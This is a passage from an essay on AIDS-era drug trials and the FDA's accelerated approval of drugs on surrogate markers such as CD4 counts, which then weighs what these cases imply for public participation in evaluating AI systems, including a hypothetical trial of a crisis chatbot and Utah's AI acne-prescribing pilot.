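Events contradicted her second point. Researchers had completed the trial by April 1992, and they published it that August as *A Controlled Trial Comparing Continued Zidovudine with Didanosine in Human Immunodeficiency Virus*. (Zidovudine is AZT and didanosine is ddI.) Patients who switched to ddI did better, as their CD4 counts had suggested they would. The result applied to people who had already taken AZT for some time. Dolin, Amato and colleagues later found in *Zidovudine Compared With Didanosine in Patients With Advanced HIV Type I Infection* that AZT seemed to be the better first drug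 for patients who had taken little or none of it.

At the same April meeting, the committee considered ddC. Enthusiasm for the drug came largely from ACTG 106, which tested ddC with AZT in fifty-six very sick patients. At the higher doses, their CD4 counts rose by about 120 on average, from a starting point below 100. The researchers had designed the study to find a safe dose, so it had no comparison group. Patients took ddC without waiting for more evidence. People made it in basement laboratories, and the director of a New York buyers club estimated that as many as 10,000 Americans were taking it by late 1991.

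The manufacturer, Hoffmann-La Roche, wanted ddC approved for use on its own, but the committee found no evidence to support that. It voted eight to three to recommend ddC in combination with AZT, pending the results of a larger trial, ACTG 155. Cotton voted no again. She said that the FDA had asked the committee to "pound" the data into a scientific conclusion, and that doctors would end up with many drugs and no way to tell which ones worked. Kessler promised that if the marker proved misleading, the FDA would put "the genie back in the bottle".

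### What the longer trials found

The first bad news was about AZT, which had earlier appeared to help people who had HIV but no symptoms. In August 1989 a monitoring board had stopped ACTG 019, a trial of the drug in this group. After an average of fifty-five weeks, 33 people on placebo had developed AIDS, compared with 11 on a low dose of AZT and 14 on a high dose. CD4 counts had also risen. The FDA soon extended AZT's approval to everyone with HIV and a CD4 count below 500, which increased the drug's potential American market more than tenfold.

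British, Irish and French researchers were running a similar trial, called Concorde, and decided to continue it. They thought ACTG 019 had shown that AZT delayed AIDS for a while in a small number of people, but not that starting early was better in the long run. They assigned 877 people to take AZT at once and 872 to take a placebo until they developed symptoms. In April 1993 they reported that the early group had higher CD4 counts but no other benefit. Three-year survival was 92 per cent with early treatment and 93 per cent with later treatment, and the two groups developed AIDS at similar rates.

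American researchers and West Coast activists raised two reasonable objections. The trial used twice the dose of AZT that had since become standard. After ACTG 019, the organisers had also let participants with low CD4 counts take AZT openly, so 282 of the 872 people in the delayed group started it before they had symptoms. The analysis still counted them in that group. This standard practice, called intention to treat, keeps the groups as alike as random assignment made them, but it can hide a real benefit if many people in the comparison group take the drug.

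The objections became much weaker in 1994, when Paul Volberding, who had led ACTG 019, published a longer follow-up of its participants. The initial benefit had faded, and those who started AZT early lived no longer than those who started late. Volberding had warned in his original article that this might happen. The ACTG 019 results were correct for the first year, but the FDA had used them to recommend treatment that could last for many years.

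ACTG 155 tested the ddC decision directly. Fischl, Stanley and colleagues, who published it as *Combination and monotherapy with zidovudine and zalcitabine in patients with advanced HIV* (1995), had assigned 1,001 patients to AZT, ddC (zalcitabine) or both. Margaret Fischl presented the results at the international AIDS conference in Berlin in June 1993:

| Treatment | Became seriously ill or died |
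|---|---|
| AZT alone | 42% |
| ddC alone | 43% |
| AZT and ddC | 39% |

The differences were not statistically significant. The combination raised CD4 counts more than the single drugs did, as it had in the small study, but patients on it did not live longer.

Fischl emphasised one subgroup, patients who began with CD4 counts between 150 and 300, who did seem to benefit from the combination. NIAID issued a press release with that message, then hurriedly replaced it with one saying that the treatments were similar overall. Activists from the Treatment Action Group (TAG), who a few years earlier had wanted ddC as fast as possible, attacked Fischl from the audience. "You have staked your career on these drugs," David Barr shouted. "I have staked my life." Mark Harrington pointed out that this subgroup had the fewest illnesses and deaths, so its result was the least reliable.

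The researchers replied that they had chosen the subgroups before seeing the main results. They also argued that the trial was a hard test of the combination. Participants had taken AZT before, so their virus may already have been resistant to it, which would have left only ddC working. Many had stopped all their drugs because of side effects but were still counted as treated. When the researchers excluded events more than two months after a patient stopped treatment, the combination did better. They acknowledged that this kind of analysis is prone to bias, because people who stop taking a drug are often sicker than those who continue.

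James defended the marker itself. He said researchers should check whether the individual patients whose counts rose did better, instead of comparing group averages. But sorting patients by whether their counts rose gives up the advantage of random assignment, since those patients might have done well anyway.

Together, the two trials showed that a rise in CD4 count did not reliably mean longer life. Neither proved that the counts were useless, and the ddI result still stood. Two and a half years after the Berlin conference, ddC was still one of the six approved drugs against HIV.

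### The fight over saquinavir

These results divided the activists. In 1994 Hoffmann-La Roche was preparing to seek accelerated approval for saquinavir, a protease inhibitor, based on a single twenty-four-week study. TAG objected that quick approval rewarded companies for producing more mediocre drugs like AZT, and that some companies were neglecting the confirmatory trials they were required to run. "We have to take the drug company's word for it that the drugs work," Spencer Cox of TAG told the *New York Times*. "That's supposed to be empowerment?"

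TAG proposed a trial of up to 5,000 people that would measure sickness and death, with expanded access to saquinavir in the meantime. Patients could then have taken the drug before the company was allowed to sell it as one that works, whereas accelerated approval allows both at once.

Project Inform was alarmed and gathered signatures from activist groups across the country for a statement defending accelerated approval. Brenda Lein, who answered its hotline, said the New Yorkers had lost touch with patients who needed something now. TAG's members, several of whom had HIV, replied that they had learned from years of hype to be careful. More than forty activist groups gave their views at an FDA hearing in September 1994. Some, from the Midwest and the South, said that activists on the coasts did not speak for them. Kessler kept the policy, and the FDA approved saquinavir in late 1995 for use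 with other drugs.

By then researchers had a better marker in viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood. New tests for it showed that the virus multiplied at an enormous rate even in people who felt well. Fauci, once the best-known champion of CD4 counts, said in 1994 that viral load was fundamentally better. TAG was wary of what it called a new toy for frustrated scientists, and wanted its large trial to test the marker along with the drugs.

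The protease inhibitors soon succeeded where AZT and ddC had not. In a trial of 1,090 people with AIDS, all of whom could also take older drugs, 4.8 per cent of those given ritonavir died, compared with 8.4 per cent of those given a placebo. The FDA gave ritonavir full approval in early 1996 because of this result. The older drugs also proved more valuable than they had seemed in 1993. According to BioWorld, Fauci said that ACTG 175, which tested AZT, ddI and ddC alone and in combination, was the first trial to show conclusively that such drugs could reduce deaths among people at an intermediate stage of infection who had no symptoms.

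This gave each camp some support. Project Inform had been right that better drugs were close and that patients would want them at once. But the ritonavir trial undercut Delaney's 1991 claim that survival trials were no longer feasible. If a drug works well enough, a trial can show it quickly, but finding out that a drug like ddC adds little takes a long trial.

### Accelerated approval since the 1990s

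The FDA now uses accelerated approval mostly for cancer drugs. By the end of 2008, the agency had approved 90 applications based on surrogate markers and ordered 144 confirmatory studies, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. Of the 90 approvals, 79 were for cancer, HIV/AIDS or inhaled anthrax.

In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals granted between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in 20 cases, or 43 per cent. Yet the FDA had converted 29 to full approval, because it sometimes accepted a second surrogate, such as the time before a tumour starts growing again, as confirmation of the first. Another 10 had been withdrawn for that use, and 7 were still unresolved. In more than half of the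 cases, patients had taken the drug for years without anyone establishing that it helped them live longer or better, though this does not prove that the drugs don't work.

Congress responded in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and it has a new procedure for withdrawing drugs whose trials fail. The agency did not explain how it would use these powers until it issued draft guidance in December 2024, which Raver, Valentine and colleagues (2025) welcomed as "much needed" in *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Accelerated Approval*. But AgencyIQ's *For the first time, FDA explains how it plans to implement* noted that the draft mostly avoided the question of when a trial counts as under way. The FDA addressed that question in a second draft in January 2025.

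FDA leaders have since said, in a recorded conversation published by the agency, that they prefer a single trial for both accelerated approval and confirmation. A company wins accelerated approval based on an early look at a surrogate marker, then follows the same patients for another year or two to confirm the benefit. The company doesn't have to recruit for a second trial, and the confirmatory study is under way from the start. However, patients in the comparison group may switch to the drug once it is on sale, which could cause the same problem that arose in the Concorde trial.

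Accelerated approval remains contentious. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026), from ICER, an American institute that assesses the value of medicines, says that few drugs attract as much public scrutiny as the small minority approved this way. One of them is RP1, a melanoma treatment made by Replimune. The Cancer Letter reported that the FDA's second rejection of the drug worried oncologists and patients. On the third submission, the agency's advisers voted ten to three in favour, and the FDA granted accelerated approval. The Cancer Letter described the advisers as accepting weak data "amid political outcry" to give the company a chance to finish its Phase III trial.

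## Which parts of the case carry over to AI oversight

Proposals for an "FDA for AI" have circulated since 2017, but AIDS activism seldom comes up in them. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is a long study of what AI regulators could borrow from the agency. Its history of the FDA covers drug scandals and the laws that followed, and attributes faster approval to pressure from industry and Congress. The central figure in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) is Harvey Wiley, a government chemist who tested suspect ingredients on volunteers known as the "Poison Squad".

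People who want the public to have a say over AI mostly choose precedents other than AIDS activism. Making Science Public's *Participation at the core* (2025) explains that the sociologist Alondra Nelson looks to genomics and its framework for ethical, legal and social questions. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* draws on nuclear weapons, biotechnology and the polygraph. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, some AI safety activists want to copy the climate movement.

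*How public involvement can improve the science of AI* (Matias and Price, 2025) is the closest match to the AIDS activists' argument. It argues that involving affected people makes AI evaluations more accurate. Nathan Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell, and Megan Price directs the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The paper's abstract does not mention AIDS, and Matias's bibliography for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Readings on What Tech Governance Can Learn from Public Health*, does not include Epstein among its more than 85 works.

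Stubblefield, who does cite Epstein, applies the case to nuclear power, arguing that small reactors suit community governance because of their scale and that residents' experience could guide how they run, as patients' experience guided drug policy. Stubblefield overlooks that AIDS patients already knew the disease and many of the drugs, while few towns have lived with a small reactor, and that a reactor can run without its neighbours' help. Stubblefield also dates accelerated approval to 1987, five years too early.

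None of these works tests whether the AIDS case applies to AI, so the point-by-point comparison below and the chatbot example that follows it are original except where a source is named.

### What affected people add to an evaluation

In HRDAG's *The Data are Clear*, Price writes that many scientists think involving affected communities is ethically right but fear it will make the science worse. AIDS researchers had the same worry about loosening the entry rules for their trials. Matias and Price reply that affected people can improve how researchers design an evaluation, collect its data and interpret its results.

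HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* illustrates a measurement problem with a hospital AI that is supposed to improve patients' health. Costs are easy to track, so researchers may use them to stand in for health. But costs also fall when patients stop going to the doctor, and patients are well placed to point this out. Cost is a surrogate marker here, and it can mislead researchers as CD4 counts did.

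Price's most detailed example concerns the Chicago police. For years the department published its own summaries of citizens' complaints but withheld the text. In 2020 a federal judge ordered it to release the complaints after a lawsuit by the Invisible Institute, a journalism organisation. The institute received a mass of unsorted documents and organised hundreds of volunteers into reading groups to categorise some of them by hand. Tarak Shah of HRDAG and the institute's data director, trina reynolds-tyler, then trained a machine learning model on the volunteers' categories and used it to sort the rest.

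The volunteers categorised some incidents as sexual assault or rape, although the police had recorded them as something more routine, such as an improper search. A model trained on the police department's labels would have learned to repeat the mistake. The volunteers also noticed many complaints that officers had not responded to missing persons reports. These complaints led reynolds-tyler and Sarah Conway to an investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize.

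The example is good evidence that outsiders can correct a measurement. It is weaker evidence about AI evaluation, because the AI was used to study the police and was not itself being tested. The institute also needed a court order to get the data.

Another of their examples did involve testing an AI system, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child protection workers in Pennsylvania decide which allegations of maltreatment to investigate. HRDAG and the American Civil Liberties Union found that it unfairly labelled certain families "high risk". But Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that the tool had reduced racial disparities in those decisions. Both findings could be right, because a tool can treat some families unfairly and still be fairer overall than the workers were without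 it. Families can describe the unfairness, but researchers need a comparison group to show whether the tool made decisions more or less fair overall.

### How much say affected people have had so far

Two studies from 2023 found that public participation in AI was narrow in practice, despite being popular in principle. *Going public* (2023), a study of commercial AI labs based on twelve semi-structured interviews, found that labs favoured "narrowly scoped, rapid input consultations" and seldom involved the public in deciding what problem to solve (quoted in Cohen and Suzor, *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, 2024). Cohen and Suzor also cite Delgado and colleagues (2023), who found that consultation often covered only separate parts of a system, such as its user interface. Twelve interviews can't show how common a practice is, but the two studies had similar findings.

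Companies have run larger exercises. Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its chatbot Claude, Meta tried citizens' assemblies, and OpenAI paid for research on democratic ways to govern AI. Cohen and Suzor object that the companies still chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

More recent projects have let participants set the criteria. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a two-year project in which researchers worked with residents to evaluate AI-generated images of public spaces. In six workshops, 28 people listed 634 concepts describing an inclusive public space. Another workshop and 34 interviews reduced these to 35 criteria and then to six. Participants also wrote 440 prompts for the image generator, and the project collected 35,510 annotations. The residents chose the questions, a step that Mark Harrington had accused experts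 on trial methods of ignoring. But they got no power over whether a company could release an image generator.

*AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) reports that people from minoritised communities who took part in AI design sessions described them as substantive and wanted them to continue. This is encouraging, but it measures participants' opinions of the sessions, not whether anyone built a better system. The community of researchers who do this work is also growing. More than a hundred people contacted Matias and Price about their paper, and the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *Participatory AI Research Network* (2026) grew out of that response.

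Britain offers a more official route for public input. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Research Engagement Report* covers focus groups, a public deliberation, an open meeting and polling. Participants were at least giving their views to a body that advises on the rules, and the commission's deputy chair is England's Patient Safety Commissioner.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks down

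AIDS researchers had to listen to patients because they could not run trials without them. AI companies rarely depend on the people their systems affect. They can train a system on data they already have, test it on standard questions and hire contractors to grade the answers. If one group refuses to help, they can usually find another. Parthasarathy and Katzman describe in *Bringing Power In* how a Google contractor, trying to make facial recognition more accurate, paid unhoused Black men in Atlanta a few dollars each to play with a phone that photographed their faces without their informed consent. People can sometimes obstruct a system that operates in public, as San Francisco activists did when they put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars. But obstruction gives them less influence over how a company tests its product than enrolment gave AIDS patients over trials.

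Activists also need a decision-maker to pressure. ACT UP could surround the FDA because no company could sell a drug without its approval. AI Now attributes most of the agency's power to this control over market entry, and notes that AI companies face no equivalent. By late 2026, Congress had not required federal approval before a company releases a general-purpose AI model. AI regulators mostly act after someone has been harmed, which is when the FDA is weakest.

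Government bodies do control some specific uses of AI, however. The FDA reviews AI systems that count as medical devices, and states control who may prescribe drugs. New York State banned facial recognition in schools after its technology office found that the systems would violate students' civil rights even if they became more accurate. Public bodies can also decline to buy a system. In Detroit, the community group We the People Michigan used a policy brief from the University of Michigan to challenge the city's spending on gunshot detectors. AI Now thinks FDA-style review works best for particular applications, because no one can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance. Activists may therefore get further with a school board or a medical regulator than by demanding that every large model be licensed.

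Affected people have to find one another before they can organise. People with AIDS shared a diagnosis, and many lived in neighbourhoods with their own newspapers and political groups. A job applicant rejected by a hiring program may not know that the program exists, let alone who else it rejected. Cohen and Suzor add that the public affected by a general-purpose model keeps changing as people find new uses for it. Disclosure can help. A 2021 New York City law requires yearly bias audits of hiring software and lets candidates request the data collected about them. Parthasarathy and Katzman consider the audit rule too vague, but it at least lets applicants know that there is software to ask about.

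Organising is easier where people already share a place. Residents near a Pittsburgh factory had complained about its pollution for years before computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University came to their meetings. They were already organised, as gay communities were before AIDS. The residents and scientists built a system that combined reports of smells with smoke images and air quality data. Federal officials then agreed to review the factory's compliance, and its owner announced later that year that it would close.

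The activists' aims also differ. Most AIDS activists wanted drugs sooner, which suited drug companies and won the deregulators' support. People who object to an AI system usually want a company to delay it, restrict it or take it off the market, all of which cost the company money. The AIDS movement's one prominent campaign for restraint, over saquinavir, failed partly because other activists opposed it. Gonsalves stresses that even in the movement's early years faster approval was only one aim, because most of the drugs awaiting approval did not work well enough.

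Some people affected by AI want more of it, or want it sooner. Price and Von Raesfeld (2026), one of whom is a patient expert, warn that people discussing guardrails for medical AI can overlook patients who are waiting for care. In their example, a patient gets an alert that their condition may be getting worse but can't get a doctor to see them. A movement of people affected by AI would probably split over access, as the AIDS movement did.

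The difference between the two cases that is hardest to overcome is who bears the risk. Martin Delaney could argue that a dying man should decide for himself whether to take a toxic drug, since he was the one it might kill. AI Now distinguishes the "users" of an AI system, who buy it, from its "subjects", the people they use it on. When a housing authority installs facial recognition, it is the user and the tenants are the subjects, so it cannot accept a risk for them as a patient can for himself. This weakens the argument for early access but strengthens the argument for giving affected people a say, because they did not choose the risk and often cannot avoid it.

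### Token seats and binding powers

Critics of participation worry that companies will use it as publicity. Cohen and Suzor cite Sherry Arnstein, who warned in 1969 that powerful institutions could consult people, change nothing and then claim to have considered every side. Parthasarathy and Katzman add that taking part is a burden, and that marginalised people may face constant requests for help, receive little or no pay and see their advice ignored.

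Their remedy is to tie deliberation to decisions. Their example is a programme by two American funders, Borealis Philanthropy and the Ford Foundation, to involve people with disabilities in technology. An advisory committee of people with disabilities spent a year setting the programme's priorities and then chose its first grantees. AIDS activists had insisted on the same thing when they held out for votes on the ACTG's committees.

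The reply works only if the institution cannot easily take the power back. NIAID was a public agency, answerable to Congress and exposed to protest, whereas a company can dissolve a panel it created. Parthasarathy and Katzman recall that Google fired Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its ethical AI group, after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. Cohen and Suzor therefore want some checks to come from outside the company, including a separation of powers and independent sources of information. Binding powers would also make it more important who gets a seat, a question AIDS activists never settled.

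### A worked example: a chatbot and people in crisis

Suppose a company wants to release an updated chatbot and needs to know whether the new version harms people in a mental-health crisis. The example and its numbers are invented.

The company's safety team would probably write test messages, such as one from a user who says they want to die, and ask clinicians to grade the replies. A good reply might show concern, contain no dangerous information and give the number of a crisis line. People who have been through a crisis might ask whether the user closed the app and told no one, whether the chatbot helped them reach someone they trusted, and whether it started to agree, over a three-hour conversation, that things were hopeless. A company working alone is likely to grade only single replies, because doing so is quick and cheap.

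The choice of test messages also determines which users a test covers, much as entry rules determined which patients AIDS trials covered. The easiest person to test for is an adult who says plainly, in English, that they are suicidal. The test may leave out a teenager who uses slang, someone with mania who feels wonderful, and someone who asks for homework help and never mentions their distress.

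Suppose the new version gives a good reply to 95 per cent of the test messages, up from 80 per cent. This score is a surrogate marker, and the outcome that matters is whether fewer people hurt themselves. The score could rise while the outcome gets worse, as happened with the heart drugs that suppressed extra beats but increased deaths. For example, if users feel that the chatbot is brushing them off when it refers them to a crisis line, some may stop talking to anyone.

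Under a rule like accelerated approval, the company could release the new version based on its score, as long as a confirmatory trial was already under way. The company would randomly assign consenting users to the old or the new version and, if they showed signs of crisis, follow them for three months. Users would have to consent in advance, since they may be unable to during a crisis. Suppose 1 per cent of the people in crisis who used the old version needed emergency treatment for self-harm, compared with 0.8 per cent for the new one. The trial would need about 35,000 people in crisis in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

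A large AI company has enough users for a trial to confirm its product's benefit, but it cannot see what happens to them after they log off. Users would have to answer surveys or share medical records, and those who fared worst might be the first to drop out. The company would need the cooperation of people who have been through a crisis, as AIDS researchers needed patients. Those people could ask for something in return, such as a say in what the trial measured. A legal duty to confirm the benefit would therefore give affected people some of the bargaining power they now lack.

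Withdrawal would also take preparation. The company would have to keep the old version running and agree before releasing the new one on what result would require switching back. A regulator would need the power to order the switch, because the company would have a strong incentive to explain away a bad result. AI Now points out that a drug stays the same while many AI systems keep changing. If the company updated its chatbot every month, a three-month trial would produce results for a version no longer in use. The regulator would have to decide which updates require a new trial. And if the company had let people download the model, it could not recall their copies.

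Utah is already trying a conditional release, though for a much milder problem. A state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Supervision loosens in three stages:

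1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterward.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

These stages will catch common mistakes more reliably than rare ones. If the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, that upper limit falls to 0.6 per cent. The physician's approval is also a surrogate marker, because it shows whether the AI prescribes as a doctor would, not whether patients' skin improves. But doctors have long experience with acne creams, so their approval probably predicts the outcome better than a benchmark score would for the crisis chatbot.
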